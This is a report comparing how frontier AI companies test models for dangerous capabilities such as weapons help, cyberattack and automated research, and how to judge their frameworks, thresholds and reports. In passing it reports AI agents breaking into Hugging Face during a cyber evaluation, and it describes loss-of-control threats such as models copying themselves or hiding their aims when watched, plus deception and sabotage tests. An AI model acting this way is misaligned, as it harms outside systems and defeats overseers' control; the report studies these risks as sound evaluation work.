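# Comparing how frontier AI companies evaluate dangerous capabilities, and judging which does it best

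## What do AI companies test for, and what do they publish?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as guide someone through making a biological weapon or break into well-protected computer systems on its own. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, run these tests before they release a model and sometimes during training. The largest have also published safety frameworks, policies that set out which abilities are dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. The test results appear in a system card (some companies write "model card"), a report published with the model. OpenAI describes its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment.

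METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write their own, and four more have since made the same promise. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks side by side, lists twelve published as of December 2025.

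### What else is in the report

A system card also contains ordinary benchmark results, which measure how good a model is at useful work such as coding or mathematics. The same test can also serve as a dangerous-capability evaluation if a company ties it to a threat and a threshold. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for a model to fix, is a standard measure of coding skill. Anthropic did this with a hard subset of those problems, using them as an early checkpoint for automated AI research in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a table compiled in late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

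Alignment tests measure what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers, among many other things, whether the model respects warnings, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and whether it leaves a honeypot (a planted temptation) alone during difficult hacking problems. A model could do badly on all of these tests and still be too weak to harm people at scale, or do well on them and still be able to design a pathogen for someone who gets around its refusals.

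Sabotage of a model's own developers is the one case where ability and inclination can't be treated separately. A model would need both, so a company worried about sabotage has to measure both. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on misalignment with ability, claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then considers how likely harmful inclinations are and whether Anthropic's defences would contain them.

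Companies also test safeguards, the protections they put between a model and a malicious user. These are mainly filters that screen questions and answers, and testers attack them with jailbreaks, tricks for getting round them. (A model's trained refusals count partly as safeguards and partly as inclinations.) Testers who want to measure a model's ability remove the safeguards, because a blocked question tests the filter rather than the model's knowledge. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, did this for its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, testing the model with OpenAI's biological content filters off. For the same reason, companies sometimes test a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals.

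Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as a single model with two sets of safeguards, a stricter one for general users and a looser one for vetted individuals and organisations. Testers would therefore get one result for both when measuring ability, but two when measuring safeguards.

The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, includes findings about ability, inclination and safeguards within a few lines of each other, and readers have to tell them apart themselves. On ability, Anthropic reports that the model equals or beats Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the card. On inclination, it reports that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared when working as an agent without the extra protections used in production. On safeguards,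 it reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which doesn't mean that the model is weak at hacking.

### One biological evaluation, from threat to decision

Every dangerous-capability evaluation has six parts, each leading to the next: a threat scenario, a capability threshold, a test, a result, a conclusion, and a decision. Anthropic's November 2026 work on Claude Mythos 5.2 is an example.

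In the threat scenario from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes wants to develop a new chemical or biological weapon with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. The team has enough money, but it would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists (Anthropic suggests hundreds), few of whom are available for such work.

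A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or some other response. A model reaches this threshold when it can do the missing specialist's work at every stage, from designing the agent to spreading it. Anthropic labels this level CB-2 in its system cards. The lower level, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and Anthropic already treated Mythos 5.1 as having reached it.

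Testing for CB-2 directly would require a weapons programme, so Anthropic had expert teams work with the model on substitute tasks and had graders score their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings. There were two scenarios, each with 16 participants. Thirteen participants in the scenario on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and 14 in the one on rare earths said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. However, no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model repeatedly misidentified minor variations on existing work as new ideas.

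Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 is very good at supporting literature review and computational analysis, is poor at judging novelty and technical priorities, and falls short of CB-2. The company then released the model in the same two forms as before, and Fable 5.2 has the stricter biology and cybersecurity safeguards.

The conclusion seems reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees with it, but he also asks what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. Companies can settle that in advance by setting an indicator threshold, which is a test score or finding that they will treat as a sign that a model has reached a capability threshold or may soon reach it. Anthropic concedes in its policy that it currently cannot be very specific in advance about which evaluations will decide the matter. The low feasibility score may also be partly due to the surrounding software, because the teams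 reported problems with the product and its tools that did not necessarily reflect the model's ability. A real weapons programme would also have much longer than the test's 16 hours.

### The dangers that companies test for

Biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research each appear in most of the frameworks that METR compared. Some companies also include loss of control and manipulation.

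Companies usually group biological and chemical weapons under one heading. Several also include radiological and nuclear weapons, and the full group is commonly abbreviated CBRN. The tests range from multiple-choice questions on virology, to troubleshooting laboratory protocols, to team exercises like the one above.

To test a model's cyberattack skills, testers commonly use capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests put the model on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many steps. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on ranges of 25 to 50 machines that it had developed with Carnegie Mellon University.

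The worry about automated AI research is mostly about speed. Anthropic reasons that a model able to do the work of AI researchers could accelerate progress so much that every other threat develops very quickly. The tests use tasks similar to a research engineer's work. For example, OpenAI had GPT-5 replicate machine-learning papers and attempt tasks drawn from OpenAI's own code changes.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it, for example because it has copied itself to other servers or hides its aims when it knows somebody is watching. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances.

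Manipulation covers persuasion at scale, such as election interference. Anthropic scores how well a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign, and it used a helpful-only version of Opus 5.5 for this test. The test is a dangerous-capability evaluation by the definition at the top of this section, but Anthropic puts it under "agentic safety", apart from the tests that belong to its policy, so headings don't reliably show what a company has tested.

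### The companies and their documents

The table gives the frameworks of the five companies this report mainly compares. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI follow METR's December 2025 list, but I added loss of control to Meta's entry because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) credits Meta with provisions on it.

| Company | Safety framework | Domains |
|---|---|---|
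| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattack; AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | CBRN; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
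| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cyberattack; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyberattack; loss of control |

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version tied each level of capability to required protections and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still tests for cyberattack capabilities, but reports the results alongside its policy evaluations rather than as part of them. The rewrite also introduced Risk Reports, which combine capabilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgment. A system card therefore no longer contains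 the full argument. For example, the summary of the Opus 5.5 card rates the risk of catastrophic misalignment as "low" in one sentence and refers to the August Risk Report for the reasons.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs its main decisions and sets a High and a Critical threshold in each of three "Tracked Categories". In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. This second framework has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a Tracked Category. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The breach occurred in July, when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing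 AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated November 17, is still organised by Tracked Category, with separate chapters for capabilities and safeguards.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It reports on Gemini 4 Argon, its autumn 2026 frontier model, in two documents: a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety and security report, by Mowshowitz's count in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

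In 2025, Meta and xAI published far less about individual models. Meta mentioned tests on chemical and biological weapons in its card for Llama 4 but gave no details of its methods. xAI described its biological and cyber tests for Grok 4 in two pages. Such brief reports limit how much outsiders can examine, though they don't show that the testing was poor.

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had no safety framework by June 3, 2026, the evidence cutoff for the Future of Life Institute's index. In an earlier table, which leaves out Mistral, the institute found no mention of biological, cyber or AI-research evaluations for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. It is fair to say that these companies publish little or nothing about dangerous capabilities, with two qualifications. The three Chinese companies are subject to national laws and standards that shape what they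 disclose. Reviewers for the index also praised Alibaba Cloud for openness about its models' misaligned tendencies, though this doesn't show whether the models have dangerous abilities.

### Why the comparison matters

Outside organizations such as SecureBio and METR do some of the testing, but usually the company that built a model designs, runs and interprets the evaluations, writes the report, and then bases its release decision on the results.

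Test results can change which safeguards a model needs before release, as they did for OpenAI's Astra in 2026. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations from the past few days and expert assessments. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, reported that the model did meet the threshold, the first from OpenAI to do so, and needed stronger safeguards before release. In November, OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in AI self-improvement, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which launched the same day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

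These episodes are evidence that self-testing can work. OpenAI published an inconvenient verdict, which was also expensive if Constantin is right that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. But the expense also gives companies a reason to prefer the less expensive verdict in close cases, and outsiders see few of those cases. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

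In its policy, Anthropic chose flexible arguments over fixed tests. It warns that "one actor's view of what constitutes good risk assessment" may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to judge which arguments are adequate. For now each company largely judges its own, so two equally capable models can end up with different safeguards because their makers tested them differently.

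## What makes one company's evaluations better than another's?

Each of the six parts of an evaluation (threat scenario, capability threshold, test, result, conclusion, decision) can go wrong. A company may overlook a threat, or test for it with tasks that have little to do with it. It may define the dangerous level so loosely that no result could count as reaching it. The score may be low because the testers gave the model one try and no tools. The report may leave out what a reader needs to interpret the score, and the company may conclude more than the score supports. The results may arrive too late to affect the release, or the test itself may do damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. Because the company that makes these choices profits from the release, it also matters whether anyone else checked them.

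The table describes three levels of practice for each of the seven criteria. Strong practice includes everything listed under adequate, and a company that meets only part of a cell's description belongs one level lower.

| Criterion | Weak | Adequate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and validity of tests | Skips a major danger, or tests only textbook knowledge | Tests every danger in the framework with tasks that resemble the hard parts of the threat | Gives evidence that scores on these tasks predict success at the real thing |
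| Precision of thresholds | Refers to "severe" harm or "significant" help and stops there | Names the attacker, the task and the scale of harm | Fixes a score or finding before testing, with a safety margin |
| Strength of elicitation | One attempt by the release version, refusals included | Helpful-only model, suitable tools, several attempts | Trains the model further on similar tasks, repairs trivial failures, and shows that more effort would add little |
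| Completeness of reporting | A verdict, or a score without a method | Scores, methods, model version, and a human or earlier model for comparison | Number of attempts, uncertainty, failed runs, and results that tell against the company's conclusion |
| Soundness of the conclusion | Infers safety from one low score | Claims no more than the tests support and states the doubts | Rules out other explanations for a low score, or treats the model as past the threshold |
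| Timing and safe conduct | Tests after release, or lets agents reach outside systems | Tests a near-final version before release, in isolation | Also tests before internal deployment, repeats the tests as the model improves, and attacks its own containment first |
| Independent checking | None, or an unnamed partner's approval | A named, qualified evaluator tests the model before release | The evaluator also examines the company's own tests and publishes without its approval |

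By this measure, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is adequate but not strong, because the company described the threat in detail but did not specify in advance what evaluation result would decide whether a model had reached the threshold.

Most of these demands are older than the current models. By 2024, people who tracked the companies were asking them to publish methods as well as results, to test helpful-only models with good tools and many attempts, to read transcripts for failures with trivial causes, to leave a margin below each threshold, and to give outside evaluators access before release. A company could do nearly all of this without having a single test that measured the right thing, so validity shares the first row here.

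Some of the demands have since entered regulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it promise to match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about, give their testers the model version with the fewest safeguards, and allow enough time for testing. The chapter suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. Companies also promise independent external testing, unless the model is no riskier than an earlier one or they searched properly and found nobody qualified.

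Time and access matter especially for outside evaluators. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an evaluator's access to the model, the information the company supplies, and the time it allows. When a system card names a well-known evaluator, readers should look for all three, because even an expert can't check much with only a chat window and a few days.

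### Does the test match the claim?

A test's validity depends on the claim it is used to support, and a claim needs more support the further it goes beyond what was tested. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is reasonable evidence that the model can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert.

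Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers drawn from the same work, turns this into three questions: what exactly does the company claim, what did it test, and do the two match? The brief is mainly about companies that exaggerate their models' capabilities, but the questions work just as well for dangerous-capability evaluations, where companies are instead tempted to understate what their models can do.

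Suppose a company gives its model a multiple-choice quiz on virology. If the model does badly even after the testers have made a real effort to help it, it probably lacks knowledge that an amateur attacker would need from it. The company then has some support for a rule-out claim, which is a claim that its results show the model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model does well, it may still be unable to rescue a failed experiment, so the high score doesn't establish that it is dangerous. But the company can no longer use the quiz to rule danger out and needs a harder test.

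An uplift trial, which compares people who have a model's help with people who don't, comes closer to measuring the threat, but it can still measure the wrong thing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes how AI help can raise scores by making answers more fluent or longer without improving the underlying skill. Graders in a weapons trial would have to judge whether the plan would work rather than how expert it sounds.

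No company evaluates dangerous capabilities perfectly. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies that tested models available up to mid-2025 for properties such as deception and self-replication. They asked whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the findings would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last question, and for the most dangerous properties they suspect that none could, at least under responsible research practices. Weapons tests have the same limit, so strong practice in the table means having evidence that the substitute tasks predict performance on the real ones, rather than having a perfect test.

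### A good test, a good report and a safe model

How well a company tests its model, how fully it reports the results, and how safe the model is are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A company can run an excellent weapons exercise and publish one sentence about it, while another spends thirty pages on a quiz that every recent model passes. A company can also test well and report fully on a model that is very dangerous, and a small model that nobody has tested may be safe.

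Elicitation is where it is hardest to separate the quality of a company's testing from the quality of its reporting. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what each company's report disclosed about it. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 mentioned helpful-only training, scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and repeated steps) and prompting, but did not specify which evaluations used which. The testing may have been excellent, but a reader can't find out how hard OpenAI tried to draw out the model's abilities on a particular biology test. The institute found no mention of elicitation for Llama 4 or Grok 4. That is poor reporting, but the quality of the tests is unknown.

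*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments cover what a model can do rather than the risk it poses. The risk also depends on the safeguards, who gets access, and whether somebody can steal the model. So the company with the best evaluations may not have the safest models.

The company with the best evaluations may even publish the most alarming reports, because better tests detect more dangerous abilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, careful testers would detect the ability 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the careful testers find nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55). If the careless testers find nothing, it falls only to about 41% (0.35 out of 0.85). Both companies would report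 that they found nothing, but the careless company's report would be much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, and most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. Positive findings mostly avoid this problem, because the model has demonstrated the capability. OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capability was also evidence that the company's tests could produce an unwelcome result. If another company had an equally capable model and reported no such finding, it would need to explain why.

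Companies should get credit for tests whose results would have been different if the model had different capabilities, whether or not those tests find a danger. A company with a weaker model may have no dangerous capabilities to find. An alarming demonstration can be as badly designed as a reassuring one, and it also helps advertise the model's power.

### How much should published evidence count?

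Published evidence should count heavily, because it is the only evidence that outsiders can examine for every company. Any company can easily say that it ran further tests in private. If such assurances counted as much as published results, the company that described itself most favorably would rank first, and no company would have a reason to publish unflattering results. Publication also improves the tests, since outside experts can point out flaws in the methods. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives this as a reason for fuller reports, and compares three model reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting these evaluations.

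Judging companies by the detail they publish can reward good writing, and a polished report can hide a weak test. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scored twelve companies' frameworks for the nonprofit SaferAI. They could score whether a framework contained a threshold, but not whether the company had set it too high to catch anything. Detail still tends to expose weak tests, as long as readers score the test and the report separately. Critics can object to the 16-hour limit in Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 exercise only because Anthropic disclosed it. But detail doesn't help when a company leaves out its worst result, so somebody independent has to see the full set of results.

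Good work that a company keeps private is harder to judge. Stelling and colleagues admit that they may underrate companies with strong internal practices but sparse documentation, and overrate companies that promise a lot and don't follow through. They note that xAI launched Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results. They answer that companies ought to document their practices publicly anyway. Perhaps a better answer is that a company can solve this problem whenever it likes, by publishing the work or showing it to an evaluator who is free to discuss it. Until then, the work should be rated "not shown", which means the company gets no credit but isn't accused of anything. A ranking can therefore identify only the company that has demonstrated the best evaluations, and another company could be doing better work in private.

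Some details of biology evaluations really are unsafe to publish. A question about enhancing a virus could help the wrong reader, and so could a model's best answer to it. But this danger justifies withholding much less than companies might like. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of participants in a trial, the number of attempts the model had, whether the testers had removed its refusals, or how human experts scored on the same questions. A company can share the unsafe details with outsiders it trusts to keep them secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that public transparency alone can't close the gap for this reason, and proposes four levels of outside verification. But according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, most current arrangements are roughly at the lowest level, with limited testing and restricted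 access.

A fair rule for biology evaluations is that a company loses marks for withholding its methods and scores, but not for withholding its questions and answers. Private evidence should earn credit once a qualified outsider has examined it and publicly reported which conclusions it supports.

### When the ranking depends on the weights

Once a reader has scored two companies, it is tempting to add up the scores. Suppose weak counts as 1, adequate as 2 and strong as 3, and two companies have these scores on five of the criteria:

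| Company | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total, equal weights | Total, first two doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 16 |

Two reasonable weightings of the same scores can rank the companies differently. With five equally weighted criteria, Company B leads Company A by 12 points to 11. If the first two criteria count double, A leads by 17 to 16. A scores one point higher than B on each of the first three criteria and two points lower on each of the other two, so A leads exactly when the first three carry more than two thirds of the total weight. They carry 60% under equal weights and 71% when the first two count double.

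The ranking also depends on how many points each level earns. If adequate practice earns 1.5 points instead of 2, because moving from adequate to strong is the difficult step, A leads 11 to 10.5 even with equal weights.

The same thing happens with real scores. Stelling and colleagues put Anthropic's framework at 34% and OpenAI's at 33%, averaging four equally weighted parts. OpenAI did better on identifying risks and on analysing them, and Anthropic on treating them and on governance. Without governance, which is the part furthest from testing, OpenAI would lead by about 33% to 29%. (These scores are for 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic has since rewritten its own.)

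One company is better than another if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one, because changing the weights or stretching the scale cannot put it behind. If neither company meets this standard, a ranking is informative only if it comes with its weights, and ideally with the weights at which the order would reverse.

Adding up scores also assumes that strength in one part of an evaluation makes up for weakness in another, which is doubtful when each part depends on the one before. Excellent reporting, for example, doesn't make up for testing the wrong ability. Uuk and colleagues avoid this assumption by classing a study's evidence as speculative if the study gets the lowest grade on any of their three kinds of validity. A similar rule would put B ahead of A, because B has no weak scores and A has two.

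### What makes a comparison fair

A fair comparison between companies uses evaluations from the same domain. Skill at cyber testing is weak evidence of skill at biology testing, which needs different experts and tasks, so a company's overall score can be misleading.

The models should also be close in release date and ability. Standards rise, so a card from early 2025 will look less thorough than one from late 2026 even if it was good for its time. Weaker models also need less testing, and the European Commission's chapter says the effort should be proportionate to the risk. It makes sense to compare OpenAI's work on GPT-6.2 with Anthropic's on Mythos 5.2, since both models came out in November 2026. Comparing either with Meta's card for Llama 4 would mostly show how standards have changed over time.

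Finally, a comparison should use the same kind of document for each company. SaferAI's first scorecard drew on everything the companies had published. Stelling and colleagues limited the next one to frameworks, partly because some companies publish far more than others and model cards vary so much in depth. The choice affects the ranking. On frameworks alone, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Frameworks record what companies promise to do and system cards record what they did, and a company can be good at one and poor at the other. Titles don't reliably show which documents are comparable. An Anthropic system card should be compared with both Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 4 Argon and the much longer safety report that came with it, because the model card alone would look skimpy.

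However, the companies don't have to run the same tests. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to make models misbehave, argues that using the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. Two companies could give the same virology quiz, one to a helpful-only model and the other to a model that refuses half the questions, and the scores would not be comparable. Conversely, two quite different hacking tests might each be good enough to detect a dangerous model.

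## How exactly do companies define a dangerous level of ability?

Companies usually define a capability threshold in words. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology, for example, if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Because this description is not itself a test, testers also need an indicator threshold, such as a score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

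A framework needs both a written description of the danger and a test score that stands for it. Once every model gets full marks, nobody can tell from the score alone what the company was worried about or what should replace the test. If the framework has only a description, the company can look at any result and decide that the model's assistance wasn't quite meaningful. The score should also be set some way below the dangerous level, because tests miss things and models improve between rounds of testing.

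Stelling and colleagues describe a complete version of this, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company first states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its protections work, and sets a level for each. If the danger reaches its set level, the protections must reach theirs, or the company pauses.

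No AI company does all of this. Every company that was scored got less than 25% for stating how much risk it accepts. It is fairer to compare companies on whether an outsider could tell from a published result that a model had reached the dangerous level, whether the company set that level before the test, and what the company must do if a model reaches it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's High level covers models that significantly increase the risk from existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical level covers models that open a new route with no precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The wording below is slightly shortened from the April 2025 framework.

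| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to equipment, makes a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
| Cyberattack | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

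OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. This is a good choice because if OpenAI compared each model with the previous one, each increase could look small while the total grew very large. Anthropic does something similar for CB-2, giving the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline.

But an outsider would struggle to say which targets are "reasonably hardened" or which flaws are "operationally relevant". OpenAI does set numerical "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. If a model stays below them, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group may conclude without further testing that the model isn't High. A score above them doesn't by itself make the model High. The group can order deeper work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts, and the final decision rests on "holistic judgment".

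The framework also contains almost nothing about the tests themselves. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, makes this complaint, expresses moderate concern about the thresholds (especially the cyber ones), and concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment". When OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in September 2026, it cited experts' findings and a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It did not cite a score it had set in advance as the threshold for Critical ability.

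OpenAI defines the required responses more clearly than the thresholds that trigger them. A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release and tighter security during development. If it reaches High in cybersecurity, it also needs protections against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI uses it widely in-house. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

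But OpenAI writes that standard itself. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that point. On August 18, 2026, eleven days after the company's warning about Astra, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the update as still to come. Two weeks later the company judged its new safeguards for Astra sufficient for release.

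### Anthropic

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. The weapons must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. This threshold is close to OpenAI's High level, although OpenAI's wording covers only creating the threat.

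CB-2, the level at which a model can replace a scarce weapons specialist, has changed more. The 2025 policy, as METR quotes it, had a threshold called CBRN-4 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, including by substantially accelerating existing work. According to its revision log, Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold for novel weapons again in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern".

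The current wording is more concrete because it specifies what a weapons team lacks, but it is probably also harder to meet. If the threshold counted acceleration, the time saved in the Mythos 5.2 exercise would be hard to dismiss. Under CB-2, Anthropic can reply that the teams still needed a specialist.

Anthropic writes the definitions of both levels before it tests a model, but it doesn't set in advance which test result would show that the model has reached either one, so an outsider couldn't tell from a published score whether it had.

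Anthropic's commitments for models that cross CB-2 also require less than it recommends for the industry. It plans to extend its existing protections (filters on questions and answers, vetted access, rewards for people who report jailbreaks) to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak or steal the model. That would probably require security at about SL4, a demanding level on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations on its own.

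Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks when it published the card for Claude Opus 4.7, and version 3.4 of its policy still doesn't include one. The company does act on its cyber results, since it released Fable 5.2 with stricter cyber safeguards. OpenAI is clearly ahead here because it has a Critical threshold, which is vague but allowed the company to announce that Astra had met it.

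### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The wording for these three companies is that of their 2025 frameworks.

Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each Critical Capability Level as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause it. In version 3.0 of the company's framework, as METR quotes it, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when its help to attackers with low to medium resources leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The first cyber level is defined the same way, but for high-impact cyberattacks.

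Stelling and colleagues want companies to set limits on expected harm, which is the right quantity in principle. But no test of a model can measure it, because it also depends on how many people want to attack and how competent they are. Google DeepMind deals with this by setting alert thresholds on its early-warning tests. These thresholds sit below the dangerous level, so they flag a model that may reach that level before the next round of testing. An outsider can use them if Google DeepMind publishes both the alert threshold and the model's score.

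Meta starts from catastrophes and lists the threat scenarios that could lead to them. In one biological scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". The first cyber outcome on its list is the automated, end-to-end compromise of a corporate network with best-practice protection. These descriptions are the most testable in the five frameworks, because evaluators could check whether novices can carry out the protocols with the model's help, or whether the model can compromise a simulated corporate network.

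Meta rates a model's risk as critical if the model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and as high or moderate depending on how much it would help. If Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk, it must stop development. The word "uniquely" is a problem because, read literally, it excludes a model if a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible. The threshold could therefore move whenever another developer releases a dangerous model.

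xAI is the company that relies most on numbers. Its August 2025 framework set a limit for release: the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. Anyone with the queries could check that. But the figure measures how often the model refuses, which is a safeguard, and a model that could design a pathogen would pass as long as it usually declined to. METR also found no provisions in xAI's framework on eliciting a model's full ability or on how often to test, and it found both in the other four companies' frameworks. xAI describes its thresholds and metrics as ones it "may utilize", which leaves it free not to.

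| Company | Could an outsider tell? | Fixed before the test? | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No, the wording needs judgment | Indicators yes, the final decision no | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until it has specified safeguards |
| Anthropic | No, and cyber has no line | The wording only | Maintain protections, and extend them at CB-2 |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Only if it publishes alert thresholds with scores | Alert thresholds yes | Mitigations, with conditions for halting |
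| Meta (2025) | Partly, because some scenarios describe observable tasks | The scenarios yes, a passing score no | Stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk |
| xAI (2025) | Yes for refusals, no for ability | Yes | Conditions for halting release, none for halting development |

### The pledges to pause

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the promise to pause, which was the best-known feature of the original. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses to build protections while others carry on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The remaining commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that competitors are doing the same. In April, version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

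The argument is reasonable, since a lone pause might well achieve little, but every other company can make it too, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* covered an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed the lost commitment among his complaints about the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Mowshowitz agrees that they did. But they don't replace the promise, because Anthropic made each decision at the time and could have chosen otherwise.

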